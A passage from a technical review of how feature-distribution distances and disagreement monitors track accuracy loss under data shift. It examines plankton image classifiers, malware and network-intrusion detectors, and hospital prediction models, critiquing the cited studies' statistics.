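Label shift was not the main cause either. Under pure label shift, the classifier's recall for each class stays the same, so we can calculate the new accuracy from those recalls and the new class proportions, as in the earlier example of low-income applicants. Any further loss must come from a change in how the organisms look within each class. In Greifensee, measured accuracy was consistently below the calculated figure, and the gap was about as large as the whole drop from 92 percent. But the two kinds of change tended to occur together, so Chen and colleagues could not fully separate them.

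### From photographs to a distance

To measure the change in appearance, Chen and colleagues described every image with 67 numbers, such as the organism's height, area, roundness, average colour and blurriness. The networks' input was the pixels, not these descriptors. Many of the descriptors overlap, so they applied principal component analysis, which replaces the descriptors with uncorrelated combinations ordered by how much of the variation they capture. They kept enough components to cover more than 95 percent of the variation and computed the Hellinger distance for each. They then took the unweighted average, so a component that captures little of the variation counts as much as the largest one.

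For the main result, they computed the distance separately for each class, for instance between one day's water fleas and those in the training set, then averaged over the classes. This requires labels, as with the rotating checkerboard.

They compared the distance with the loss of accuracy and the loss of F1, both relative to the training set. For a class with precision P and recall R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Averaging F1 over the classes gives a rare species the same weight as a common one, whereas accuracy depends mostly on the common ones. On one of the ten days, one easily recognised species dominated the images, and accuracy was high while F1 was low. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images show one species, which the classifier labels correctly 98 percent of the time, and the other 100 are spread evenly over 20 classes whose images it labels correctly half the time. Accuracy is 93 percent, but the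 average recall over the 21 classes is 52 percent.

### Larger distances, larger losses

The losses grew with the within-class distance, and the loss in F1 followed it more closely than the loss in accuracy did. Chen and colleagues call the correlation "visible" but give no coefficient. They also fitted lines to the individual classes on each day, including lines for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the loss. All the lines rose with the distance, so classes that had changed more tended to lose more, at the low and high ends of the range of losses as well as in the middle.

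The same relationship appeared in the study's most robust model, a combination of three larger networks that was 83 percent accurate on the ten days. But this model lost less F1 than the MobileNet at the same distance. A distance threshold that corresponds to a serious loss for one classifier may therefore be too strict for another, even with the same camera and images.

Chen and colleagues also computed the distance for each descriptor separately, to find which changes in the images lowered F1. For the most sensitive descriptors, F1 fell by more than 0.07 for every 0.1 of distance. These included measures of colour, shape, size, blurriness and orientation, and none stood out. Variation in colour saturation was one of these descriptors, but adjusting the colours of new images to match the training set did not improve the results. A descriptor's distance can therefore rise as F1 falls even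 if the change in that descriptor is not the cause.

The Hellinger distance correlated better with the losses than the two alternatives tested, which the paper calls Wasserstein distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, the paper's formula for Wasserstein distance averages the absolute differences between corresponding bins. This is total variation distance multiplied by a constant, and it ignores how far the data have moved, so the paper doesn't show how a true Wasserstein distance would have performed. Kullback–Leibler divergence works poorly with empty bins, which are common when a class has only a few images.

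### The effect of rare classes

Small classes can also produce a correlation between distance and F1 even when the organisms look the same as before. Chen and colleagues excluded classes with fewer than ten images from the distance calculation, but a histogram of ten images is still very rough. With ten equally filled bins and a very large reference set, chance alone gives a Hellinger distance of about 0.46 for a class of ten images and 0.11 for a class of 100.

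F1 also falls when a class is rare. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of a species and wrongly assigns 1 percent of all other images to it. If 100 of 1,000 images show the species, the classifier makes 90 correct identifications and 9 wrong ones, and F1 is 0.90. If only 10 do, it makes 9 correct identifications and about 10 wrong ones, and F1 is 0.62. So when a species becomes rare, its distance rises and its F1 falls, even if neither its appearance nor the classifier has changed.

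This may partly explain why F1 followed the distance better than accuracy did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that F1 is artificially low for small classes and that the size of the daily samples makes the distances uncertain. Class size can't explain the whole result, because recall doesn't depend on it and also fell as the distance grew.

### The version without labels

An operator with a new day of unlabelled images can compare only the whole day with the whole training set. Chen and colleagues also tested this comparison, and they estimate that a distance of about 0.12 goes with a fall in F1 of around 10 percent. With 1,000 images in ten bins, chance alone would produce a distance of only about 0.03, so it would explain little of a distance of 0.12.

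The paper is inconsistent about how well this method works. According to the main text, it is reasonable for F1 but not for accuracy. According to the appendix, neither the loss in F1 nor the loss in accuracy correlates well with the distance, and a confident estimate for new data would need more work or more data.

One reason for the weaker result is that a distance computed over a whole day's images also responds to changes in the class proportions. When an easily recognised species multiplies, the day's distance from the training set grows, while accuracy may rise. F1 may still fall because the other species have become rare. A label-free distance could track F1 more closely than it tracks accuracy without showing whether the classifier has become worse at recognising any species.

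The classifier's confidence is a simpler signal than the Hellinger distance because it needs no descriptors, components or bins. A classifier gives each image a score for every class, and its confidence is the highest score. In the most robust model, average daily confidence correlated well with the Hellinger distance, and days with higher confidence had higher accuracy. The distance may therefore add little to a prediction of accuracy that already uses confidence, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

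Confidence can also be used to flag individual images. The most robust model had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 63 percent of images. When it classified only those, average precision rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but average recall fell from 0.82 to 0.64 because the model left some organisms unclassified. A distance between two sets of images can't flag individual images, since it gives one number for the whole day. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and Xie, 2025) later tested 22 methods of detecting single plankton images unlike the training data.

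Lower accuracy on single images also matters less if the errors cancel out in the counts that ecologists use. *Toward AI-Driven Phytoplankton Event Detection from Image Classification* (Rohan, Shayan and colleagues, 2026) grouped a classifier's predictions for images from the Gulf of Naples by place and day. The predicted share of eight target groups had a correlation of 0.97 with the share found by experts, although accuracy still declined when the classifier was applied to images from Swedish waters. In Greifensee, the estimated populations were also not strikingly wrong, even with the weaker models.

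### Ten days and sixty days

Ten days are too few to establish how closely accuracy follows the distance. If the correlation across ten days were 0.6, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. The many classes within each day are not independent observations, because they share the same water and light.

Chen and colleagues also chose the Hellinger distance after comparing it with the alternatives on the same ten days, which favours whichever measure happened to fit those days best. They could have avoided this by choosing the measure on some of the days and testing it on the rest. They acknowledge a similar problem with their classifiers, which they also selected on the ten days, and say they would need new data to measure the classifiers' true performance. The study also used a single camera in a stable lake, which kept many sources of change small. They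 expect larger shifts elsewhere, but it is unknown whether the same relationship would hold there.

An earlier study covered more days and found only a weak relationship between feature distance and loss of accuracy. In *Validation methods for plankton image classification systems* (2017), González, Álvarez and colleagues report that ecologists often find plankton classifiers do worse on new samples than in tests. Images taken on the same day tend to resemble one another, so a random split that puts some in the training set and others in the test set makes the test easier than real use. González and colleagues therefore argue that the unit for estimating error should be the sample, not the individual organism.

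They held out each of 60 sampling days in turn and trained support vector machines and random forests (collections of decision trees) on the others. Accuracy tended to be lower on days at a larger Hellinger distance, but Chen and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. The distance measured changes in the classifiers' own inputs, the image descriptors, so it should be a better guide to accuracy here than in Greifensee, where the networks took pixels as input.

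### Image models that the operator cannot inspect

A company that buys an image classifier may have no access to its internal workings or training data. In *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models* (2024), Piano, Garcea and colleagues tested whether the Hellinger distance can still detect drift in this situation. They passed the images through a separate, publicly available network, used its internal activations as features, and compared windows of 1,000 images. They raised the share of altered images from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points.

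Piano and colleagues measured the classifiers' performance in two of their three tests. It fell by more than 0.17 when they added small disturbances designed to mislead a classifier of everyday objects, and by more than 0.21 when they coloured handwritten digits that the classifier had seen only in grey. The Hellinger distance rose in both cases. But the distance and the loss both depended on the share of altered images, so they had to rise together if the alteration was harmful and detectable. Piano and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two, and these tests can't show whether the distance would distinguish harmful alterations from benign ones.

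The third test, which comes closer to that question, used a model that divides invoices into parts such as headers and tables. Piano and colleagues added coloured backgrounds or background pictures to the invoices. Their earlier work had shown that the pictures barely affected the model. The table gives the AUC of the distance as a drift detector, which here is the chance that a window with altered invoices has a larger distance than a window without them.

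| Alteration and source of the features | 10% altered | 20% altered | 30% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured background, invoice model itself | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coloured background, general image network | 0.822 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Background picture, invoice model itself | 0.503 | 0.536 | 0.606 | 0.763 |
| Background picture, general image network | 0.752 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

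Once the nearly harmless pictures appeared on a fifth of the invoices, the distance detected them almost perfectly with the general network's features but hardly responded with the invoice model's own. Piano and colleagues suggest that the model suppresses the pictures internally, so they have little effect on its output or on a distance computed from its features. Castellani and colleagues had found a similar reduction in false alarms when they monitored a network's internal representation, but doing so also made them miss some harmful changes. An operator without access to the model cannot monitor its features, and a general network may respond to many changes that the model ignores.

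## Malware and network-intrusion detectors over several years

People who write malware or break into networks change their methods to escape detection, and legitimate software changes too. Security detectors therefore lose accuracy over months and years, which makes them a good test of whether feature distances track the loss. However, few studies report both a feature distance and detection performance over the same period, and the main ones use measures related to the Hellinger distance, not the distance itself.

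### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) studied network traffic from November 2006 to December 2015. Most of it came from 348 honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. A separate server supplied the normal traffic. About 90 percent of the connections were attacks. Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent.

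Each feature's yearly histograms were compared using the Jeffreys divergence, which has the same formula as the population stability index (PSI). All features were also compared together using an optimal-transport distance related to the Wasserstein distance. For normal traffic, this distance generally grew with the number of years between two samples.

The table gives the AUC of several detectors trained on data from 2006 to 2010. An AUC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rate normal connections as more suspicious than attacks. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the support vector machine learned from labelled attacks. The others learned only what normal traffic looks like. "Binned" means the detector received ranges instead of exact values for three of the features.

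| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Small language model (BERT) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Isolation forest, binned | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Isolation forest, not binned | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Autoencoder, binned | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder, not binned | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

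Over the whole decade, performance fell as distance grew. The normal traffic of 2014 and 2015 was far from that of the training years, and every detector did badly on it. But performance did not follow distance closely from year to year. The language model's AUC rose from 0.85 in 2010 to 0.91 in 2011, was still 0.87 in 2013, fell to 0.24 in 2014 and rose to 0.39 in 2015.

Dragoi and colleagues suggest that the collapse happened partly because DNS traffic (requests that look up internet addresses) rose from 4 percent of all traffic in 2013 to 37 percent in 2014. That change alone gives the service feature a Hellinger distance of at least 0.32, so a monitor on this feature could have raised an alarm. But they chose this feature after seeing the detectors fail, and another feature had large distances between other years. They warn that performance on new data is difficult to predict from the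 distances of single features.

The same traffic also affected the detectors differently. In 2011–2013, XGBoost lost 0.01 of AUC, while the autoencoder lost 0.37 with binning and 0.03 without it. As with the plankton classifiers, no single threshold would suit all of these detectors.

The most informative comparison was between attacks and normal traffic. The attacks of 2014 and 2015 resembled the normal traffic of the training years, which explains why detectors rated them as harmless. An operator would need labels to make this comparison.

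### Old and new features in malware detectors

A distance measures change only in the features that an operator already records, but new software keeps introducing others, such as calls to a new library. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much these new features matter in *Is It Overkill?* (2023), using about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular element, such as a web address or a function call.

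The study compared three versions of a neural network. One was trained on the first three months of data and never updated. Another was retrained every month on the latest three months, but always with the 20,000 features selected at the start. The third was retrained on the same schedule, but with a new set of 20,000 features selected each time.

The version without retraining steadily lost F1. Both retrained versions kept a high and nearly equal F1, with the fixed-feature version scoring slightly higher in the later years. Meanwhile, the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in new apps. The result held with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with a quarter of the training data and with other classifiers.

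Results were similar for Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. The F1 of the detector without retraining dropped by 17 percent in early 2018, when many new text strings, such as library names, appeared in the data. But a detector retrained on only the old features did as well as one that also used the new strings. New features did help DroidEvolver, which retrains on its own predictions, when it had no true labels.

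Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that changes in the distribution of existing features cause most of the loss. They did not compute a feature distance, so they did not test whether one would track the loss. Their result also does not separate covariate shift from concept shift, because retraining on fresh labels repairs both. It does suggest that a count of new features would be a poor alarm, since that count grew 36-fold while a retrained detector that ignored all of them kept working.

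### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, report a feature distance and detection performance for about a million Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The figures below are for LightGBM, another program that combines decision trees.

| | 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
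| Malware missed | 2% | 51% | 64% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The Jeffreys divergence generally grew with the gap between years and reached 7.0 between 2014 and 2025. F1 fell as the divergence rose over the full period, but the relationship was weaker from year to year, because F1 recovered in 2019–2022 before falling sharply again in 2024. Haque and colleagues took the recovery as a sign of less drift in those years, but this infers the drift from the performance it is supposed to explain.

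Class proportions may also explain part of the fall in F1. Malware samples were scarce in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025, and scarcity lowers F1, as it did for rare plankton. AUC, which does not depend on class proportions, dropped steeply at first and then rose slightly for three of the four detectors tested, even though the later apps were further from the training data.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) described 858,859 apps by the contents of their files, by their behaviour when run in a test environment, and by which of their functions call which others. For each kind of feature, they averaged the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap from 2013 over the features. The function-call features changed most, with an average gap of 0.14 by 2025.

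If larger distances predicted larger losses, AUC should have fallen most for detectors that use the function-call features. The table shows how much AUC fell between apps from 2014 and apps from 2018–2025 for detectors trained on apps from 2013.

| Detector | File contents | Behaviour | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| XGBoost | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Support vector machine | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
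| Neural network | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Only the neural network had its largest loss on the function-call features, and the support vector machine had its smallest loss on them. The later AUC values vary widely, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.17, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the feature type that shifted most did not consistently produce the largest loss.

Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, came close to testing directly whether feature shift predicts accuracy loss on Windows malware. For successive two-month windows, they computed four measures of feature shift, including the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap, and recorded changes in accuracy. They correlated both with changes in a decision tree's rules, but did not correlate feature shift with accuracy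 changes. When the task was to separate one malware family from harmless programs, the rule changes did not reliably predict changes in accuracy. One measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 with the next change in accuracy for one family and −0.85 for another.

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used MMD alarms to decide when to retrain, and lost only a little accuracy compared with retraining on every batch. However, they computed MMD between batches of a single known malware family, which requires labels, and their three scenarios did not include retraining at random times.

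### When 1 percent of the traffic changes completely

Attackers weaken the link between distance and accuracy in two ways. When a detector blocks one method, they have a reason to switch to one it misses, so their behaviour shifts towards what the detector misclassifies. They also produce only a small part of the traffic on most networks, so even a complete change in their behaviour has little effect on the overall distribution.

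Suppose 1 percent of a company's connections are attacks, and its detector catches them all with no false alarms. The attackers then switch to a method whose feature values never occurred before, and the detector misses every attack. The feature distribution of the harmless 99 percent does not change.

In the formula H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), the harmless connections contribute 0.99 to the sum. The attacks contribute nothing, because their old bins are now empty and their new bins were empty before. So H² is 0.01 and H is 0.1, the highest value possible here. H is lower if the new attacks share some bins with harmless traffic, and it is 0.07 if their features are distributed exactly like those of harmless traffic.

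More generally, if a share f of the data changes and the rest keeps its distribution, H is at most √f and the total variation distance is at most f. MLRun's drift score is the mean of these two distances, so it cannot reach the 0.5 threshold for "potential drift" unless at least 38 percent of the traffic changes. In the example, the score is at most 0.055.

A much lower threshold would catch the new attacks but also many harmless changes. For example, a rise in the share of DNS traffic from 4 to 11 percent also gives a distance of about 0.1.

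Overall accuracy also barely reflects the damage, falling only from 100 to 99 percent. That drop is well within the general bound for a joint distance of 0.1, and the shift would count as benign under Nguyen and colleagues' limit of about 4.8 points. Security operators therefore need to look at the detection rate, the share of attacks caught, which has fallen from 100 percent to zero.

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) proposes monitoring the detector's outputs, but that does not solve the problem in this example. The share of flagged connections drops from 1 percent to zero, as it also would in a month without attacks.

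Real networks can change only slightly from month to month. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes an enterprise network in which 1,357 of 42,875 sampled connections, or 3.2 percent, had shifted in the second month. If the distribution of the other connections stayed the same, the Hellinger distance between the two months was at most 0.18.

Detection can also drop sharply within days when the attacks change. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained detectors on traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested them on Friday's traffic, whose attack types the training data only partly covered. LightGBM caught 8 percent of the attacks, and the best detector caught 28 percent. The paper reports no feature distance between the two periods.

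Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained Bitcoin fraud detectors on the first 34 of 49 time steps and measured the MMD between the training data and each later step. The MMD stayed between 0.20 and 0.31, but one detector's average F1 fell from 0.38 in steps 35–42 to 0.03 in steps 43–49.

Maganti attributes the collapse to label shift, because the share of fraudulent transactions dropped from 11.1 to 1.8 percent between steps 42 and 43. But pure label shift leaves recall unchanged, and this detector's average recall fell from 0.54 to 0.09. By step 49 fraud was back at 11.8 percent, close to its share in training, but recall was only 0.04. The fraudulent transactions had probably changed, and a distance computed mostly from legitimate transactions barely reflected the change.

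*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) checks whether each feature is still associated with the same class, which can reveal such changes but requires labels for recent malware and harmless programs.

### When harmless software changes

The distance can also rise without any loss of accuracy, for example when a company installs new legitimate software. Suppose connections from a new backup program replace 30 percent of the harmless connections in the example and have new values for ten of the 14 features. The distance for each of these ten is √0.3, or 0.55, and the average over all 14 is 0.39. If the detector recognises attacks by the other four features, it still catches every attack and flags nothing harmless. Yet the average distance is about four times the maximum in the previous example, where the detector missed every attack.

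Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless Android apps drifted more than those of malware, especially the function-call features. They suggest that changes in Android and in development practices are probably the reason. Yet in Haque and colleagues' data, which cover the same years and come from the same app archive, LightGBM flagged a smaller share of harmless apps as malware in the later years than in 2013–2014. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the more consistent behaviour of harmless apps, which is hard to reconcile with Kamol and colleagues' later finding. A simpler explanation may be that harmless apps changed without coming to resemble the malware of 2013 and 2014.

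Kalný and colleagues summarise an earlier study of Android malware by Chow and colleagues, which found that harmless apps had very little effect on the loss of performance. In Kalný and colleagues' own experiments, harmless programs often masked changes within a malware family. A monitor that pools all software can therefore raise alarms about harmless updates while missing the changes in malware that defeat the detector.

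## Hospital models and monitors that test for deterioration

Hospital staff must wait two weeks to check each prediction from a model that predicts death within 14 days, and checking an X-ray classifier takes a radiologist's time. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to monitor models without labels. They can also tolerate few false alarms, because staff who get too many start to ignore them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9 percent of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

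Researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect. Some want an alarm whenever the patients or images change, even if measured performance is steady. Others want an alarm only when the model gets worse, and have built label-free monitors for that purpose.

### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, argue for monitoring a classifier's inputs. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They had fine-tuned their classifier, which detects 14 findings such as pneumonia, on 10,000 images from early 2016.

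They compared windows of images using MMD with a permutation test and counted a p-value below 0.05 as drift. One version of the test used 512 numbers per image from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Another used the classifier's 14 outputs, and a third used both.

For the pandemic, they compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. From March 2020, many X-rays showed previously uncommon hazy patches in both lungs, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The test on images and outputs together detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

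If harm means a loss of measured performance, this was a false alarm on a benign shift. Kore and colleagues count it as a success because they want an alarm to prompt a new evaluation of the model, and they argue that steady measurements can be wrong. In their example, 90 percent of a hospital's patients are men, so it checks a triage tool each month on 90 men and 10 women. The tool gives 7 false alerts for the men and 2 for the women, a rate of 9 percent. If 90 percent of the patients are later women but the hospital keeps sampling 90 men and 10 women, the measured rate stays at 9 percent while the true rate rises to about 19 percent. (The paper gives these rates as 9.8 and 23 percent, which do not follow from its counts.) A monitor on the patients' sex would show that the sample was out of date.

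They similarly warn that a shift can affect software-generated labels as well as the classifier. This applies to their main result, because an algorithm extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A change in how radiologists described patients during the pandemic could therefore have hidden a loss of accuracy. The classifier also had no class for COVID-19, so the average AUC did not measure how well it handled the new disease.

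Averaging can hide changes too. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

The input tests were much more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images per window, the combined test detected extra images from patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5 percent of the window. Extra images from inpatients or patients over 65 had to reach 30 percent, and those from men 40 percent. With 500 images per window, the test never detected extra images from men. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Kore and colleagues also did not correct for repeated testing, so a monthly check at their threshold would raise a false alarm by chance about once in 20 months.

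A later study, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), shows that a monitor can also raise an alarm over changes that don't affect a model's outputs. The study used two public chest X-ray networks. Each network turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and its last layer computes 18 outputs as Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b a constant vector. If Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so adding δ to h changes no output. Many such δ exist because the layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. Badea and colleagues added three sizes of δ in each network. A monitor on h raised an alarm in all six cases, and a monitor on the outputs never did.

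Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, for example by blurring or brightening them. The monitor on internal numbers raised an alarm for 97 percent of these changes and the monitor on outputs for 52 percent. They measured harm by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted this harm, while signals from the internal numbers did no better than always guessing the average harm. But when they measured harm by the loss of AUC or F1, MMD on the internal numbers ranked best. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of loss matters before choosing a monitor. Badea and colleagues make no claim about clinical safety because both networks had an AUC below the minimum of 0.75 they had set.

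### How a disagreement monitor works

Models that fit the known data equally well can still disagree on new patients. Suppose one model predicts heart disease from age and another from blood pressure, and every known patient is either old with high blood pressure or young with low blood pressure. The two models agree on all of these patients. If a new hospital has many young patients with high blood pressure, the models disagree on them, and the known data do not show which model is right. A disagreement monitor treats such disagreements as a warning.

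*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned this idea into a test called Detectron. For each batch of new cases, Detectron trains up to five extra classifiers to match the known labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on as many new cases as possible. The training gives one known case more weight than all the new cases together. Detectron does the same for batches of known cases held back from training, and raises an alarm if disagreement is easier to produce on the new cases. It needs the original training data and new training for every batch, which privacy rules or limited computing power may rule out.

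D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) avoids both requirements. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three steps:

1. Train the model with a last layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability.
2. Draw a batch of known patients held back from training. For each patient, draw one set of scores from the range, and then draw a class according to the resulting probabilities. Record the share of patients whose drawn class contradicts the deployed model. Repeat this 5,000 times and keep the highest share. Doing so for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
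3. Compute the same maximum for an equally large batch of new patients, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95 percent of the stored ones.

For example, suppose the maximum is 12 contradictions or fewer in 95 percent of the known batches of 50 patients. A new batch with a maximum of 17 would set off an alarm.

In theory, D3M searches for a single rival model that performs as well as the deployed model on known data. In practice, it draws the scores for each patient separately, so the number of contradictions mostly reflects the deployed model's uncertainty about each patient. D3M may therefore miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. Sethi and Kantardzic's monitor of the uncertain region had the same weakness.

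### Detection rates and false alarms

Both groups tested their monitors on three shifts that lower accuracy. In the heart-disease data, the known patients come from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new ones from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 photographs collected to resemble those in CIFAR-10, but many models do slightly worse on it. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, some of it cancerous, and the new images come from a hospital that prepares its slides differently.

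The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on batches of 10 and 50 new cases. One version of Detectron counts contradictions, and the other uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifiers' combined predictions are spread over the classes.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |
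| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's outputs | 13% / 46% | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| Detectron, contradictions | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% / 100% | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% |
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |

With only 10 cases, the disagreement monitors did better than the other methods on all three datasets, and on Camelyon17 they detected the shift about twice as often as the best of the others. With 50 heart patients, however, the classifier trained to tell old data from new detected the shift far more often than D3M, whose results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99 percent of the shifted batches on every dataset.

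The comparison favours D3M in several ways. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of up to 10 percent, but their figures for the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5 percent. They left out the entropy version of Detectron, which beats D3M in five of the six comparisons above. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the test shifts, which a hospital could not do before a shift happened. They also repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with few enough false alarms on unshifted data, and reported only those. A hospital could copy this last step by checking the monitor's false-alarm rate before relying on it.

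All three shifts are harmful, so a method that raised an alarm at every change would get a perfect score. Another test also included a benign shift. It used records of more than 200,000 patients from the internal-medicine wards of seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, and a model that predicts death within 14 days.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues first trained the model on admissions up to mid-2017 and monitored it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021, in batches of 200 patients. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M had a low false-alarm rate compared with the other methods. This supports their claim that D3M tends not to raise alarms over benign change. But this test used only one series of records, whereas a 2026 monitor for tabular foundation models (large pre-trained models for data in tables) was tested on seven benign shifts.

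They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance fell, and every method detected the larger shifts. This comparison is a weak test of the advantage of disagreement, because such a change in age is easy to detect from the features alone. Death was also more common in the older group, at 7.8 percent against 0.8 percent, so even a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been 99.2 percent accurate for the younger group and 92.2 percent for the older one.

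### What disagreement monitors must assume

Disagreement shows that the known data do not determine the right prediction, but the deployed model may still be correct. In the heart-disease example, suppose blood pressure alone determines who is ill and the deployed model relies on it. The model is still right about every young patient with high blood pressure, but the rival model based on age predicts the opposite for all of them. An ideal disagreement monitor therefore raises an alarm even though accuracy has not changed.

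D3M's theoretical guarantee therefore protects against fewer false alarms than it may seem to. It covers shifts in which no equally good alternative model disagrees with the deployed one more often than before, but not every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues try to close this gap with a condition under which more disagreement would prove a loss of accuracy. The disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is the model's original error. But no shift can meet this condition, because the probability that two models disagree, like that of any event, can change by at most κ.

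The reasoning does work in the other direction if the true rule linking features to labels stays the same and is among the possible models. If the deployed model then becomes less accurate, at least one equally good rival, the true rule itself, must contradict it more often. D3M can still miss the loss if other rivals already contradicted the deployed model just as often on the known patients, because it then raises an alarm hardly more often than by chance. Training a more accurate model to begin with makes this less likely.

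Like feature distances, disagreement monitors cannot detect a pure concept shift. Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that detecting one requires labels. If hospitals adopt a treatment that halves deaths but is not recorded in the model's input data, the disagreement stays the same while the predicted risks become about double the true risks.

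### Testing performance with some labels

Dolin and colleagues conclude that hospitals should collect some labels and use separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The data test can run on the features alone, or on features and labels together to detect concept shift. For performance, the hospital sets the largest loss it will accept, τ. If M₀ is the old performance and M₁ the new, the test starts from the assumption that

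M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and raises an alarm only if the labelled cases make this implausible. A large change in the features can then prompt an investigation without counting as evidence of harm.

Dolin and colleagues argue for formal tests mainly because these have stated error rates. A hospital can say in advance how often it expects a false alarm and how likely the test is to detect a loss of a given size. Occasional manual reviews don't provide these figures. Dolin and colleagues also point out that regulators expect statistically valid monitoring.

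A hospital can measure accuracy directly with relatively few labels. Suppose an X-ray classifier was 90 percent accurate and the hospital wants to know whether accuracy has fallen at all. By a standard calculation, labelling about 250 randomly chosen images gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 85 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. By comparison, Kore and colleagues needed 4,000 unlabelled images to detect a large increase in male patients.

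Rare outcomes are harder to monitor. To detect the same fall in the share of deaths that a model predicts, a hospital needs about 250 deaths, or about 6,250 patients at a death rate of 4 percent. The seven hospitals in the internal-medicine records had about 36,700 patients in 2018, or about 5,200 each, so an average hospital would need more than a year to see 6,250.

Dolin and colleagues, who list the shortage of labels as an open problem, suggest several ways for a hospital to use fewer labels or get them sooner. It can label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, since the model probably performs worst on them. These cases are harder than average, so the hospital must correct their error rate before using it as an estimate for all patients. It can also use an earlier outcome in place of a later one, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues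 warn that such substitutes can become less reliable over time, much as Kore and colleagues warned about automatic labels.

### Losses that an average hides

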